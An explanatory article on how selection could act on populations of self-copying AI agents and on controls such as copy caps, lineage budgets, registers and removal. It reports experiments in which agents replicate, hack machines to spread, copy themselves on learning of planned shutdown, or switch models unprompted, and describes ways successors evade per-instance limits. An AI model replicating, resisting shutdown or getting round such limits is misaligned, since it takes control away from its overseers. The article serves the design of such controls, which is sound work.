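# Controlling selection among AI agents: limits on copying, registration, monitoring and removal

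## How selection acts on AI agents and where it can be checked

Selection among AI agents is the process by which some kinds of agent become common and others rare because they leave different numbers of copies. An AI agent is a program built around a trained model (nowadays mostly a large language model) that works through a task in many steps, running commands, browsing websites and writing files. An agent with access to a computer can in principle start further agents. If the new agents resemble the old ones, and some kinds start more than others, the population shifts towards the kinds that start more, whether or not anybody wanted them. Researchers have proposed limits on copying, registers of agents, controls on computing power and ways of finding and shutting down unwanted copies to keep that shift under human control. Judging these proposals requires some understanding of how selection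 works on software, which is mostly simple arithmetic.

### Instances, successors and lineages

An *instance* is one running copy of an agent, including the model, its instructions, its memory and its credentials (the keys and passwords that give it access to accounts and machines). If a thousand people each have the same assistant open, they are running a thousand instances. When one instance starts another, the new one is its *successor*, whether it is an exact copy or an altered one. A *lineage* is an instance and all its descendants. A *variant* is a group of instances that share an inherited trait the others lack. A variant can include instances from unrelated lineages, since two lineages can arrive at the same trait separately.

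Software agents inherit traits through several channels, whereas animals inherit almost everything through the genome. The weights, which are the numbers a model acquires in training, determine most of what an agent can do, and a successor that runs on the same weights has the same abilities and unwanted tendencies. The surrounding code determines which tools the agent can reach and how often it acts. A successor can also inherit instructions and the memory files in which an agent keeps notes for later. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a short comment in the journal PNAS (Rana and Singh, 2026), also counts tools, policies and adapters (small sets of extra weights that adjust a larger model) among these channels.

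Easily edited channels of inheritance, such as memory files, deserve as much attention as the weights. Suppose an agent's memory file holds the line "ask before renting a server", and one instance deletes the line and then starts three successors with the edited file. The successors inherit the change, but a test of the model alone would not detect it because they run on the same weights as every other instance. Unlike an animal, an agent can save what it picked up during its life to a file and pass it on.

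Text can multiply even when the models that process it are not copied. In *Self-Replicating Prompts for Large Language Models*, Stenzel, Zorn and colleagues let language models communicate only with themselves or with one another. They saw pieces of text evolve that lead whatever model receives them to answer with nearly the same text.

Individual AI agents are awkward to count. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), a mathematical model of human and AI populations that affect each other's growth, starts from the fact that instances of a lineage share weights and infrastructure, so one failure can affect them all at once. Whether instances of one type act independently therefore depends on what one treats as the individual. A thousand instances in one data centre count as a thousand individuals for most purposes, but as one in a power cut that stops them all. The running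 copy is still the most convenient unit because people can start and stop it.

### The three conditions

In 1970, the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions a population must meet for natural selection to act on it. Its members must vary, their successors must inherit some of that variation, and the inherited differences must correlate with differences in how many successors the members leave. These conditions don't require genes or any wish to survive or spread.

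Each of the conditions for selection can fail separately in software. If a company runs a million identical instances, there is almost no variation among them. If instances pick up different habits as they work but lose their memory when they stop, there is variation without inheritance. And if a scheduling program gives every instance exactly one replacement, no variant will become more common relative to the others, even if the agents differ and their replacements inherit those differences. Scholars disagree about whether AI development meets the conditions strongly enough to matter.

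*Fitness* is the average number of successors that a variant leaves in its actual environment, and *selection pressure* is the degree to which an inherited trait changes that number. An agent may leave many successors because it is useful or because it is hard to switch off, so high fitness does not imply that an agent is good.

### The Price equation

In the early 1970s George Price, an American working in London, found an equation that ties the conditions together. Take any trait that one can put a number on, say how often an agent asks a human for permission, and call it z. Let f be the fitness of an instance's variant, and let a bar over a letter mean the average over the population. From one generation to the next, the average of the trait changes by

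Δz̄ = Cov(f, z) / f̄ + E[f × (z′ − z)] / f̄

where z′ is the average value of the trait among an instance's successors and E is an average over all instances. The covariance, Cov, is positive when instances with more of the trait leave more successors and negative when they leave fewer, so the first term is the effect of selection. The second term is the effect of transmission: how far successors differ from the instance that created them, with prolific instances counting for more. If all successors are exact copies it is zero.

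*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) derives the equation and then shows how far self-designing programs depart from the biological case. When copying is exact and z is fitness, the equation reduces to Var(f) / f̄. A variance cannot be negative, so average fitness can only rise or stay level. But a program that designs its own successor may produce something quite unlike itself, rather than a copy with small random errors. The second term can then be as large as the first, and in Harris's model average fitness need not rise and can even sink towards zero. A lineage's long-run success depends on whether it keeps designing descendants that do well, rather than on how well its founder did.

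### A worked example

Exact copying is the easier case. Take 10,000 instances, of which 100 (1%) carry a trait that gives them 1.1 successors per generation on average, while the rest leave 1.0. Each instance stops once its successors are running. A variant's share in the next generation is its present share times its fitness, divided by the average fitness of the population, so the first step is 0.01 × 1.1 / 1.001, or just under 1.1%. The Price equation gives the same answer: the covariance is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.1, which after division by 1.001 comes to a rise of about a tenth of a percentage point. That looks like nothing much. It compounds, though:

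| Generation | Instances with the trait | Instances without it | Share with the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| 10 | 259 | 9,900 | 2.5% |
| 25 | 1,083 | 9,900 | 9.9% |
| 50 | 11,739 | 9,900 | 54% |
| 75 | 127,190 | 9,900 | 93% |

No instance changed its behaviour along the way. The carriers at generation 50 behave exactly as the first hundred carriers did, and the non-carriers behave as earlier non-carriers did. A monitor that compared each instance with its own past or with its parent would therefore detect no change, even though the typical agent is now different.

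A trait with a 10% advantage spreads only if it is inherited fairly reliably. If one in ten of the carriers' successors lacks the trait, a carrier leaves an average of 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 successors that have it. Agents without the trait leave an average of 1.0 successors, so the trait slowly disappears. The break-even rate of loss is about 9.1%.

### The reproduction number

Calculating the number of agents, rather than their shares, requires the *reproduction number*, R, which epidemiologists use for infections. Here it is the average number of successors that one instance leaves before it stops. If N instances all have the same R, the next generation has N × R instances, and generation t has N × Rᵗ. With R at 0.9, a thousand instances become about 349 after ten generations and about 5 after fifty. With R at 1.1, they become about 117,000 after fifty.

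When R is below 1, a single founder gives rise to an average of 1 + R + R² + … = 1 / (1 − R) instances, including itself. That is ten instances when R is 0.9 and a hundred when R is 0.99, so a lineage with R just below 1 will die out but may take a long time to do so. When R is above 1, a lineage can still die out by chance. If each instance has a 55% probability of leaving two successors and otherwise leaves none, R is 1.1, yet a lineage with one founder dies out about 82% of the time. With a hundred founders, the chance that every line dies out is negligible.

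This arithmetic assumes a lineage in isolation. *Evolutionary AI Control* (2026) says an evaluation of controls must also account for new unauthorised agents arriving from elsewhere, interactions between populations, changes in the controls, and inherited traits that help descendants evade restrictions.

Limiting the number of agents does not by itself stop selection from changing the mix of agents. Suppose some process randomly trims the population in the table back to 10,000 after every generation. R then averages 1, but the variant still goes from 1% to about 54% in fifty generations, because the trimming affects both kinds equally. Selection can also continue while both variants decline. If they leave 0.9 and 0.8 successors, the ratio of the first to the second still grows by an eighth in every generation.

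### Breeders and ecosystems

So far we have treated fitness as a number given from outside. *Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) distinguishes two ways it can arise. Under *breeder* conditions, humans set the criteria and control reproduction, as a farmer does with cattle. Under *ecosystem* conditions, selection arises in an open environment, and whatever can keep itself running and copied there becomes common. The philosopher Maarten Boudry calls these domestication and going feral. His *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* classes the methods developers use today, in which they vary prompts or models over many rounds and keep the best, as domestication.

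Harris's model is a breeder model in which humans have only partial control. They decide how much computing power each program's descendants get, and that allocation is the program's fitness, but they don't control what successor a program comes up with.

Breeding can go wrong too, because breeders select on what they can observe. If programs gain computing power through deception as well as real usefulness, both qualities evolve in Harris's model. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) similarly argues that people can test very complex systems only by examining their behaviour, which gives them little chance of finding a rare, catastrophic failure. It also describes how breeding could give way to reproduction that humans don't control. Deception gives a system leverage over people, which can expand its abilities, possibly to include copying itself with heritable changes.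 This route is plausible, but the reply sketches it in a few lines and gives no probability for any step.

Many cases fall in between. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) models 512 users who run AI assistants with minimal supervision and differ in which model they choose and what general direction they give it. From time to time, a user looks at a random peer and may copy that peer's setup, with a probability that rises smoothly with the gap between their payoffs. Humans make every choice, but none of them chooses the resulting population, which eventually fluctuates around a mix determined by the payoffs.

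### Hendrycks's argument

Concern about selection among AI agents reached AI safety mainly through Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Farmer and Belin (1991) had given an earlier warning in *Artificial Life*. They expected that within fifty to a hundred years there would be artificial organisms that reproduced and evolved very quickly away from their original design, and they urged people to begin shaping them at once.

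*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that the most influential AI agents will likely be selfish, meaning that they will act in ways that spread their own kind at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. Its first premise is that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition between companies and between militaries wears down safety measures. Its second is that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.

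Selection can favor agents that have more options. An agent under the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" can do everything that an agent under the rule "never break the law" can do, and more. It may seldom use the extra options, but when they give its owner an advantage, competitors adopt the same kind of agent. This can happen without anyone intending to build an agent that breaks the law. In Hendrycks's view, it would not be enough for some developers to build altruistic agents, because less altruistic ones from elsewhere would outcompete them. Selection could also act fast, because its speed depends on the length of a generation. At ten minutes per generation, the fifty generations in the table would take a little over eight hours.

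The credibility of this argument depends largely on the second premise. Müller and colleagues lend it some support. In the decades of experiments with evolving programs that they review, selfish replication reliably led to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems. But their claim applies to ecosystem conditions. Where humans allocate the computing power, the less scrupulous agent has the advantage only as long as its owners gain more from its extra options than they lose when someone catches it. With heavy enough penalties, the covariance in the Price equation changes sign, and selection spreads the scrupulous agents instead. The argument therefore makes a strong case that selection will not favour good conduct on its own, but a weaker case that it must favour bad conduct. Hendrycks does not treat the outcome as fixed either, and proposes work on agents' motivations,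 constraints on their actions and institutions that reward cooperation.

### Four points of control

People can check selection at four points, which follow from the two pieces of arithmetic above.

Limits on copying can cap how many successors an instance, a lineage or a whole population may have. A cap that pushes R, the average number of successors per instance, below 1 eventually ends a lineage. A rule that gives every instance the same number of successors stops selection, even in a population of millions, because it makes the covariance between traits and number of successors zero.

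They can restrict what successors inherit, for example by clearing memory files or refusing to run altered weights. This changes the transmission term. In the example, losing one successor in ten was enough to make a spreading trait die out.

They can control resources. A successor needs processors, storage and usually money, so whoever allocates these has a large say in fitness.

They can also remove instances. To bring R below 1, they have to remove more than a third of instances before those instances copy themselves if each would otherwise leave 1.5 successors, and more than two thirds if each would leave three. If removal misses some kinds of instance more often than others, it also selects for the kinds it misses more often.

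## Judging whether a group of agents can evolve

Controls on copying, inheritance, computing power and removal cost money and hinder useful work, and many deployments don't need them. If a company's support assistant runs on fixed weights, forgets each conversation and cannot start another instance, selection can act only through the company's choice of which assistant to buy next year. Selection could act in more ways on a group of three hundred coding agents that leave notes for their successors and can open cloud accounts. An operator or regulator has to work out which kind of deployment they are dealing with before choosing controls.

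### Proposed tests

Rana and Singh propose an "evolvability risk assessment", which would sit alongside the usual checks for capability, bias and deception. The assessor looks at the whole system around a model and asks whether it contains a working evolutionary loop. That means checking five properties:

- whether the system can replicate or create instances on its own
- whether prompts, memories, adapters, tools, code or policies persist in a form that successors inherit
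- whether anything changes them, such as rewriting, fine-tuning, merging models or making new tools
- which selection pressures act, for example rewards, benchmarks, user engagement, sales, survival or evasion
- what the agents can reach, from browsers and command lines to cloud services, robots and office workflows

Persistence, change and selection pressure correspond to Lewontin's three conditions. Replication and reach have more to do with who controls the process, because an agent that can start instances and rent machines by itself no longer needs a human to breed it. A deployment that lacks any one condition is cleared, at least until somebody adds a feature that supplies it. But the proposal has no scoring rule for deciding, for example, how much memory has to persist before it counts. Selection pressure is almost useless as a filter on its own, because every commercial product competes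 for customers.

Rana and Singh point to Continual Harness, a 2026 system in which an agent refines its own prompt, skills and memory during one uninterrupted run. The system has persistence and change, but a single run is one instance learning. The system would become an evolving population if its operator started several instances from the edited files, kept those that did best and repeated the process. So the assessor has to examine how people use a system as well as how they built it.

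The proposal also sets conditions for release. Agents may not acquire cloud resources on their own or deploy themselves without supervision. Developers must sign each variant and be able to revoke it. They must also run it in isolation, keep independent logs of its risky tool calls, and test before release whether it still accepts shutdown in unfamiliar situations. These rules are easy to audit because they are mostly yes-or-no, but they are safeguards and don't measure evolvability.

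Ulrich, in *AI and Ethics* (2026), instead proposes thresholds for the rate of replication, modelled on R₀, the average number of people one case infects in a population without immunity. He also proposes tiered "digital biosafety levels". In biology, these levels set stricter containment for more dangerous organisms, and a digital version would presumably set how isolated a system must be before anyone runs it. He further proposes a public register of vulnerabilities in self-modifying code and regulatory sandboxes that adapt as systems change. His scenarios involve coding agents that modify themselves, companion chatbots that seek resources and trading bots that act through a registered company. None of these requires general intelligence, so a threshold based only on a model's intelligence could miss all three.

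A threshold on R is hard to apply because estimating R precisely takes many observations. In the earlier example of a lineage with an R of 1.1, each instance leaves either two successors or none, so the standard deviation is about 1. If an observer follows n instances until they stop, the standard error of the average number of successors is about 1/√n. The observer needs roughly 400 instances to bring two standard errors down to 0.1, the difference in R between this lineage and one that only replaces itself. A regulator who waits for that much evidence already has hundreds of instances to deal with. It would be more sensible to act on an upper estimate of R, or on whether the agents can copy themselves at all.

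R also measures only growth, but the mix of agents can change while their number stays constant. A regulator would therefore need both Ulrich's threshold, to detect runaway growth, and the five properties, to detect changes in the mix.

### What agents can do towards copying themselves

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests the skills needed for self-copying separately, using a benchmark called RepliBench. Its tasks include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud provider. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks 11 of RepliBench's 20 evaluations over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models had success rates above 60%. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* says this rise took two years, but the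 dates are closer to two and a half years apart.

The 11 evaluations cover four stages of making a copy: obtaining the weights, obtaining computing power, copying the weights onto it and staying there. An agent must complete all four, so one with a 60% success rate on separate tasks can have a much lower chance of making a copy. If it had an independent 60% chance at each stage, it would complete all four about 13% of the time. In fact, models did best at obtaining money and computing power and worst at the later stages, which limit their chance of completing the whole sequence. AISI described the tasks as simplified versions of the real ones and judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would also have to avoid detection.

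Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, tested the whole sequence at once. The copy had to run separately from the original on a device the system could access, have the same functions, and be able to outlive the original. They put 32 language models into the same agent software, told each system to replicate itself without explaining how, and ran ten trials with each. Eleven of the 32 succeeded. The success rate rose with size, from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70% for one with 123 billion. The trend across models is better evidence than any single rate, because with ten trials, 10% is one success and the true rate could be from under 1% to about 45%.

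Most of the models had openly available weights because an agent needs the weights to start a lineage that can run the same model independently. This matters when judging a deployment. An agent that calls a company's model over the internet can copy its own code and instructions, but unless it has also obtained the weights, the copy stops working when the company turns off the model.

BGR's *AI can now replicate itself* criticised the same university's earlier study, in which one model copied itself in five of ten trials and another in nine of ten. It objected that the models were following instructions and could not have copied themselves without the tools that the researchers supplied. Both points also apply to the main result of the larger study, where the target was a container on the researchers' own server. They are fair objections to reading the results as a sign of rebellion, but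 they do little to weaken the finding about ability, since a malicious user can also give an agent tools and an order. Pan and colleagues also report cases in which a system working on an unrelated task noticed that people intended to shut it down and copied itself without explicit instruction. These cases show that this can happen in a staged setting, but not how often it would happen elsewhere.

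Other researchers test whether agents copy themselves without being asked. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes a test that gives agents ordinary service tasks on a cluster of servers and observes whether heavy load or scarce resources lead them to start copies of themselves. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) reports such tests on more than 20 agents and measures how often uncontrolled copying occurs and how severe it is, because a high success rate does not necessarily mean a high risk. It found that significant risks were common. *SOCK* (2025), another benchmark, grades persistence as well as replication, which is sensible because a copy that stops running within minutes has little time to make further copies.

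These results seem to conflict with AISI's statement, quoted in Transformer, that there was no evidence yet of models trying to replicate spontaneously. Whether they do depends largely on what counts as spontaneous. An agent that starts more copies when a server is overloaded is doing roughly what a human engineer would do, and its operator may welcome it. It becomes a control problem if the copies exceed what the operator allowed or keep running after the overload ends. For an ordinary company, a control problem is probably more likely to start this way than with an agent escaping.

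In May 2026, Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group, tested a harder version. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, they had agents break into vulnerable machines on a test network and start working copies of themselves there.

| Model running the agent | Weights it copied | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Qwen | 0% |
| Opus 4 | Qwen | 6% |
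| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | its own | 6–19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen | 33% |
| Opus 4.6 | Qwen | 81% |

The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* explains that the closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic could not access their own weights, so the researchers had them install Qwen, an open model from Alibaba. The 81% success rate for Opus 4.6 therefore applies only to the first replication. Its successors run on Qwen and replicate at Qwen's rate. The experiment also tested the agents' ability to replicate rather than their inclination, since the researchers had instructed them to do it.

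The reproduction number, R, is the number of machines an instance tries before it stops, times its chance of success on each. To leave one successor on average, an instance has to try about three machines if its chance is 33%, or about 17 if its chance is 6%. The researchers measured these chances on machines with weaknesses they had chosen. If only one machine in a hundred on a real network were as weak, and the rest were out of reach, the model with the 33% chance would have to try about 300 machines to do the same. The test does show that a copy can make further copies.

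On 12 October 2026, Anthropic published contained tests of self-replication on cheap household devices such as television boxes. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, models under 30 billion parameters could do the individual steps but struggled to complete the sequence. The open model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it in simplified tests that left out some security steps. Anthropic expected small models to complete the sequence autonomously by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate, but it expected such systems to spread slowly.

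Mediafax's *Inteligența artificială ar putea ajunge să se copieze singură pe dispozitive conectate* describes two experiments. In one, Anthropic ran a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 television boxes that cost about $55 each. In the other, on a closed virtual network, a model directed the spread of a second model to all eight available nodes in four runs out of five. The experiments tested running on poor hardware and spreading separately, and Anthropic has not shown the full process working reliably in an uncontrolled environment. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that running a model on cheap televisions was no major threat in itself and suspected some exaggeration. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thought the scenario worth studying but its probability unknown. That seems about right, since the forecast rests on extending a trend.

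Outside the laboratory, copies still need machines that stay available and somebody to pay for them. Albeu's *Mungesa e qasjes së qëndrueshme në serverë pengon agjentët e IA-së*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says payment and identity checks remain obstacles. It also quotes Matthew Gray of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks unauthorised copying may be more likely in a setting already built to run powerful models. If he is right, assessors should begin with the AI companies' own clusters, where the weights, processors and software needed to run the models are together.

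### From copying to evolving

None of these experiments depended on evolution, and none measured it. To show evolution in a deployed population, someone would have to find inherited differences between lineages and show that they affect which lineages last. The sources discussed here report no such case. Müller and colleagues, who are among the most worried, concede that the self-copying seen so far is "not yet a consequence of evolution", although they think it could lead to evolution.

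Exact copying produces no variation. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich class most computer viruses as a marginal case of natural selection because some spread more than others, but only their human authors produce new versions. They also ask where mutations in AI would come from. Cells make at most about one error per ten billion base pairs copied in each generation, which is enough for evolution over long periods. Copying errors in digital files depend on the equipment, and deliberate edits are a more promising source of better agents than damaged files.

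There are signs of such edits. *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* (Collins, 2026) reported that Irregular, a testing lab, had seen agents change the model they run on without being instructed to. The change is heritable if the agent's successors start with the new model, but not if the operator's launch script restores the old one every time. If inherited, the change could be very large, since it replaces nearly all of the agent's abilities in one step.

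It is also unclear how far edits would build on one another. According to *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, most self-improvement loops level off quickly. This is evidence against a lineage getting steadily better at everything, but weaker evidence against selection, which can favor some existing variants over others without improving any of them, as in the table of the 10,000 instances.

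Rana and Singh want developers of high-impact agentic systems to keep lineage records, which would let an auditor look for selection directly. The records should cover system prompts, memory states, tool libraries, adapters, merges, reward models and deployment settings. The auditor notes whether each instance had some trait and how many successors it left, then calculates the covariance in the Price equation. If the number of successors has a standard deviation of 1, the auditor needs about 800 instances with the trait and 800 without to estimate the difference in average successors to within 0.1 (two standard errors).

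Even if agents with a trait leave more successors, the trait may not be the cause. For example, the agents that skip asking for permission might belong to the richest customers, who start more agents of every kind. If the trait is harmless enough, an operator can check by giving it to some instances at random and comparing how many successors they and the other instances leave.

### Domestication or precaution

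Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development satisfies Lewontin's conditions in a minimal sense, but they reject Hendrycks's inference from this to selfish AIs. Following the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, they treat evolution as more or less Darwinian along several dimensions, such as how faithful the copying is and how far success depends on an individual's own features. AI development is not very Darwinian on several of these dimensions. Developers borrow ideas from competitors, so lines of descent get tangled. New systems often arrive in leaps rather than small steps. Most importantly, engineers can foresee some of the effects of a change and choose accordingly.

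They call the result domestication. Breeders can select for docility and obedience, and fierce competition between products does not have to favour ruthless products. They compare the AI market with those for nuclear energy and aviation, two other risky technologies. An airline may buy the cheapest aircraft, but it still needs that aircraft to land safely. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, Boudry says more simply that the outcome depends on which selection pressures act and who controls reproduction.

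The argument about control is stronger than the one about how Darwinian the process is. Bacteria often pass genes sideways, which also tangles their lineages, and this helps antibiotic resistance spread among them. Foresight offers limited reassurance, because Boudry and Friederich allow that self-improving AIs may later do some of the directing. Evolution directed by an AI would be less Darwinian than natural evolution, but it would not be domestication by humans. There is still good reason for calm as long as people decide which systems to copy and usually prefer obedient ones, as they currently do.

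In the journal PNAS, Boudry agreed that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat, but thought that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had overstated how close it was. Müller and colleagues replied mainly by appealing to precaution. They cite the Rio Declaration of 1992, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Since the range of expert opinion includes the collapse of human society, they hold that policy must address the worst outcomes in that range. They add that any estimate of the time left is unreliable because AI development is opaque and may speed itself up.

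They also compare the situation with the period before COVID-19, when people already knew how animal viruses reach humans and stricter rules could have made this less likely. In their view, waiting for the first disaster before controlling AI agents would repeat that mistake.

Precaution justifies acting before anyone has observed evolution in the wild, but it doesn't determine how much to do. The Rio wording covers cost-effective measures, whereas a rule to plan for the worst outcome that any expert takes seriously has no obvious limit and could justify banning agents altogether. The authors also note that they and Hendrycks share the same alarming intuition, but this agreement adds little, since they reason from the same theory and cite his paper.

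### Observations that would decide between them

Both sides think that AIs reproducing without human supervision would be dangerous. They differ over how near that is, and evidence could move them.

A rogue lineage that lasted several generations on machines nobody had given it would count heavily against the domestication view, especially if the surviving lineages had inherited traits that the others lacked. Albeu reports that engineers have so far contained the known incidents by switching models off. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) mentions one of these incidents, in July 2026, when OpenAI models accessed Hugging Face's systems during testing. If escapes keep happening and agents grow more capable, but R still stays well below 1, Boudry's position gets stronger.

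Domestication could also fail without any agent escaping. Suppose developers reject every agent that fails a deception test, but an independent test, never used for selection, detects more deception in each new version. The developers would then be losing control of the trait while still making every decision about copying. If the independent test instead detected steadily less deception, that would be evidence that they get what they select for.

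Until there is such evidence, an operator can reasonably match controls to the parts of the loop that are present. If agents cannot create instances, a note to repeat the assessment whenever someone adds that ability is probably enough. If agents can create instances, and successors inherit something the agents can edit, the operator should keep lineage records, because it is too late to start collecting them after an incident. If the agents can also obtain machines or money on their own, there is a case for immediate hard limits on copying, whichever side is right about how soon evolution would follow.

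## Capping the number of copies

A hard limit on copying can apply to each instance, each lineage or the whole population. A limit that looks strict for a single agent can still allow a very large lineage.

### Three kinds of cap

Suppose a platform lets each instance start up to three successors and stops the chain at a depth of four. The founder can start 3, which can start 9, then 27 and then 81, so one founder can have 120 descendants without any instance breaking the rule. With no depth limit, the tenth generation alone could have 59,049 members. A per-instance cap is easy to enforce because the program that runs an instance only has to count that instance's own successors, but any cap of two or more lets R rise above 1.

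If the whole lineage shares a budget of 20 instead, the founder can have 20 descendants in total, whatever the shape of the family tree. This is harder to enforce because descendants on different machines must draw on one allowance. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) shows how successors can together exceed their parent's limits when a platform checks each one separately. In its example, an agent is allowed to spend 100 units and occupy one place to run. It creates two successors, and each passes the check and receives the parent's full allowance, so the pair can spend 200 units and occupy two places.

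Their design instead divides the parent's remaining allowance among its successors. A budget of copies could work the same way. A founder allowed 20 copies starts three successors and has 17 left to divide among them, say as six, six and five. However the successors divide their shares, the total cannot exceed 20.

Bookkeeping errors can still break a lineage cap. If the platform starts the successors before retiring the parent in a separate step, a crash between the two steps leaves both generations active. If someone restores an old version of an agent from a backup, the copies it has already used must still count against its budget. An agent could also get a fresh budget if it were able to register its successor as a new founder, so Zhu and Wang require independent permission for every new founder. They keep these records in a ledger that the agents cannot alter. Their prototype made the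 intended decision in all 64 test replays, but their proofs assume that the ledger records every descendant.

A population cap limits the total number of agents across all lineages. It protects the operator's machines and budget, but a single lineage could still account for every agent the cap allows. An operator who wants to limit both the total load and the size of each lineage therefore needs a lineage cap as well.

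### Crow's index

Caps also change how strongly selection can act. The geneticist James Crow devised an index, now called the *opportunity for selection*, that puts a limit on this using only the numbers of successors:

I = V / f̄²

Here V is the variance in the number of successors per instance, and f̄ is the average. According to *The opportunity for sexual selection and the evolution of non-responsiveness to pesticides*, which applies the index to rats, the index I limits the change in the average of every trait, even those nobody can measure. The selection term in the Price equation is Cov(f, z) / f̄, and a covariance cannot be larger than the product of the two standard deviations. Selection can therefore shift the average of a trait by at most √I of that trait's standard deviations in one generation.

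Take 100 agents that leave 100 successors between them, so that the average is one:

| Who leaves successors | Crow's index | Largest possible shift in any trait | Highest share a trait can reach from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten agents leave ten each | 9 | 3 standard deviations | 100% |
| Fifty agents leave two each | 1 | 1 standard deviation | 20% |
| All 100 agents leave one each | 0 | none | 10% |

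In the first row, the squared numbers average 10, and subtracting the square of the mean gives a variance of 9. If the ten parents are the only agents with a particular trait, the whole next generation has it. In the second row, a trait that starts in ten agents can at most double its share.

The population stays at 100 in all three rows. A cap on total numbers therefore need not weaken selection, because the variants still compete for a fixed number of places. If the platform gives vacant places to the first agents that ask, it favours agents that ask quickly.

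*Evolutionary AI Control* calculates how much selection can increase unauthorised copying when the number of opportunities to copy is fixed. The model has ten opportunities in each of eight generations, or 80 in total. A tenth of the agents start with a trait that gives each opportunity a 51% chance of producing an unauthorised copy, against 1% for the rest. If all agents leave equally many successors, the expected number of unauthorised copies is 4.8. If agents with the trait each leave twice as many successors as the others, it is about 22.3. These figures depend on chosen inputs, so they show that the effect can be large but not how large it would be in a real deployment.

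A per-instance cap limits selection, but its effect depends on the average number of successors per agent. If no agent may leave more than k successors and the average is m, Crow's index cannot exceed k/m − 1. With a cap of two and an average of one, the index's maximum is 1. If the operator halves the average to shrink the population but leaves the cap at two, the maximum rises to 3. An operator who reduces a population should therefore lower the individual cap too, or spread the reduction evenly.

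### Using the index

An operator who can't test reliably for deception can still count successors. *Measuring maternal line selection driven by differential survival in ex situ collections* uses the index similarly, to monitor plant collections kept for conservation. The count must include agents that left no successors. In the table's first row, someone who traced only the parents of the current instances would find ten parents with ten successors each and calculate a variance of zero.

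The index gives only an upper limit on selection because, as *Opportunity for natural selection among some selected population groups of Northeast India* points out, people also have different numbers of children for social and cultural reasons. Similarly, if agents start successors purely at random, at an average of one each, the index will be about 1 even though no trait is favoured. A low index is therefore reassuring, while a high one is a reason to check whether the differences in the number of successors are inherited.

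The operator could also allocate places by lottery, a milder rule than giving every agent exactly one successor. Some agents would still leave several successors and others none, but their traits would not affect their chances.

Both rules would also stop the selection that operators want, such as selection for agents that write better code. Operators could keep that selection by giving agents no control over how many successors they leave and having people choose better versions in a separate step. This keeps the population under breeder conditions, but the usual weaknesses of breeding remain.

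### Generation time

Crow's index sets a limit per generation, so the limit over a day or a month also depends on how long a generation lasts. An index of 1 with a new generation every month allows a shift of at most one standard deviation a month. An index of 0.01 allows at most a tenth of a standard deviation per generation, but with a generation every ten minutes, or 144 a day, the daily limit is about 14 standard deviations, provided that new variation keeps arising for selection to act on.

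*Limits on the evolutionary rates of biological traits* gives a version of the bound in ordinary time. Selection can change a trait's average no faster than the trait's standard deviation multiplied by the standard deviation of the variants' growth rates. If the growth rates have a standard deviation of 0.05 per hour, the average can move by at most 0.05 trait standard deviations an hour, or 1.2 a day.

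An operator can slow selection by making each instance wait before it starts a successor. In the earlier example of a spreading trait, fifty generations take about eight hours at ten minutes each. With a compulsory wait of one day, they would take fifty days, which gives people time to notice the change. But many users want sub-agents because they start at once, so this rule suits long-running agents better than helpers on a coding task.

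### Who gives permission

Under a cap, somebody has to decide which agents fill the available places. In the most centralised proposal, which comes from research on robots that evolve, Eiben, Ellers and colleagues (2021, *Robot Evolution*) suggest letting robots reproduce only at one or a few reproduction centres. Staff at a centre could count the robots, limit daily production, test new robots before release and halt evolution by shutting the centre down. The researchers thought it very unlikely that robots would find a way to reproduce elsewhere, but suggested controlling the supply of some ingredient the robots need as a safeguard.

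For software, the equivalent would be a service with the sole power to start instances. It would be easier to bypass than a robot factory, because an agent doesn't need printers and assembly arms, only its files and a computer that will run them. The agents that Air and colleagues tested at Palisade obtained both by breaking into other machines. A central service is still useful inside a company, where it can enforce all three caps from one set of records.

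A person could instead approve each copy. Takashita (2026), in *Reachability, Not Observation*, treats this as a branching process. If each instance asks to start b successors and the approver grants a share p of the requests, the average number of successors per instance, R, is b × p, and the lineage can keep growing once p exceeds 1/b. With four requests per instance, the threshold is 25%. If the approver grants half of them, R is 2, and a lineage with one founder has about a 91% chance of growing without limit, assuming the decisions are independent. Takashita concludes that above the threshold only a finite budget of activations contains the population.

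In the model, the approver does not consider how many copies already exist. An approver who sees a running total can refuse every copy beyond some number, but is then enforcing a lineage or population cap. Approving each copy is therefore useful for judging whether a particular successor is acceptable, but much less useful for limiting the number of copies.

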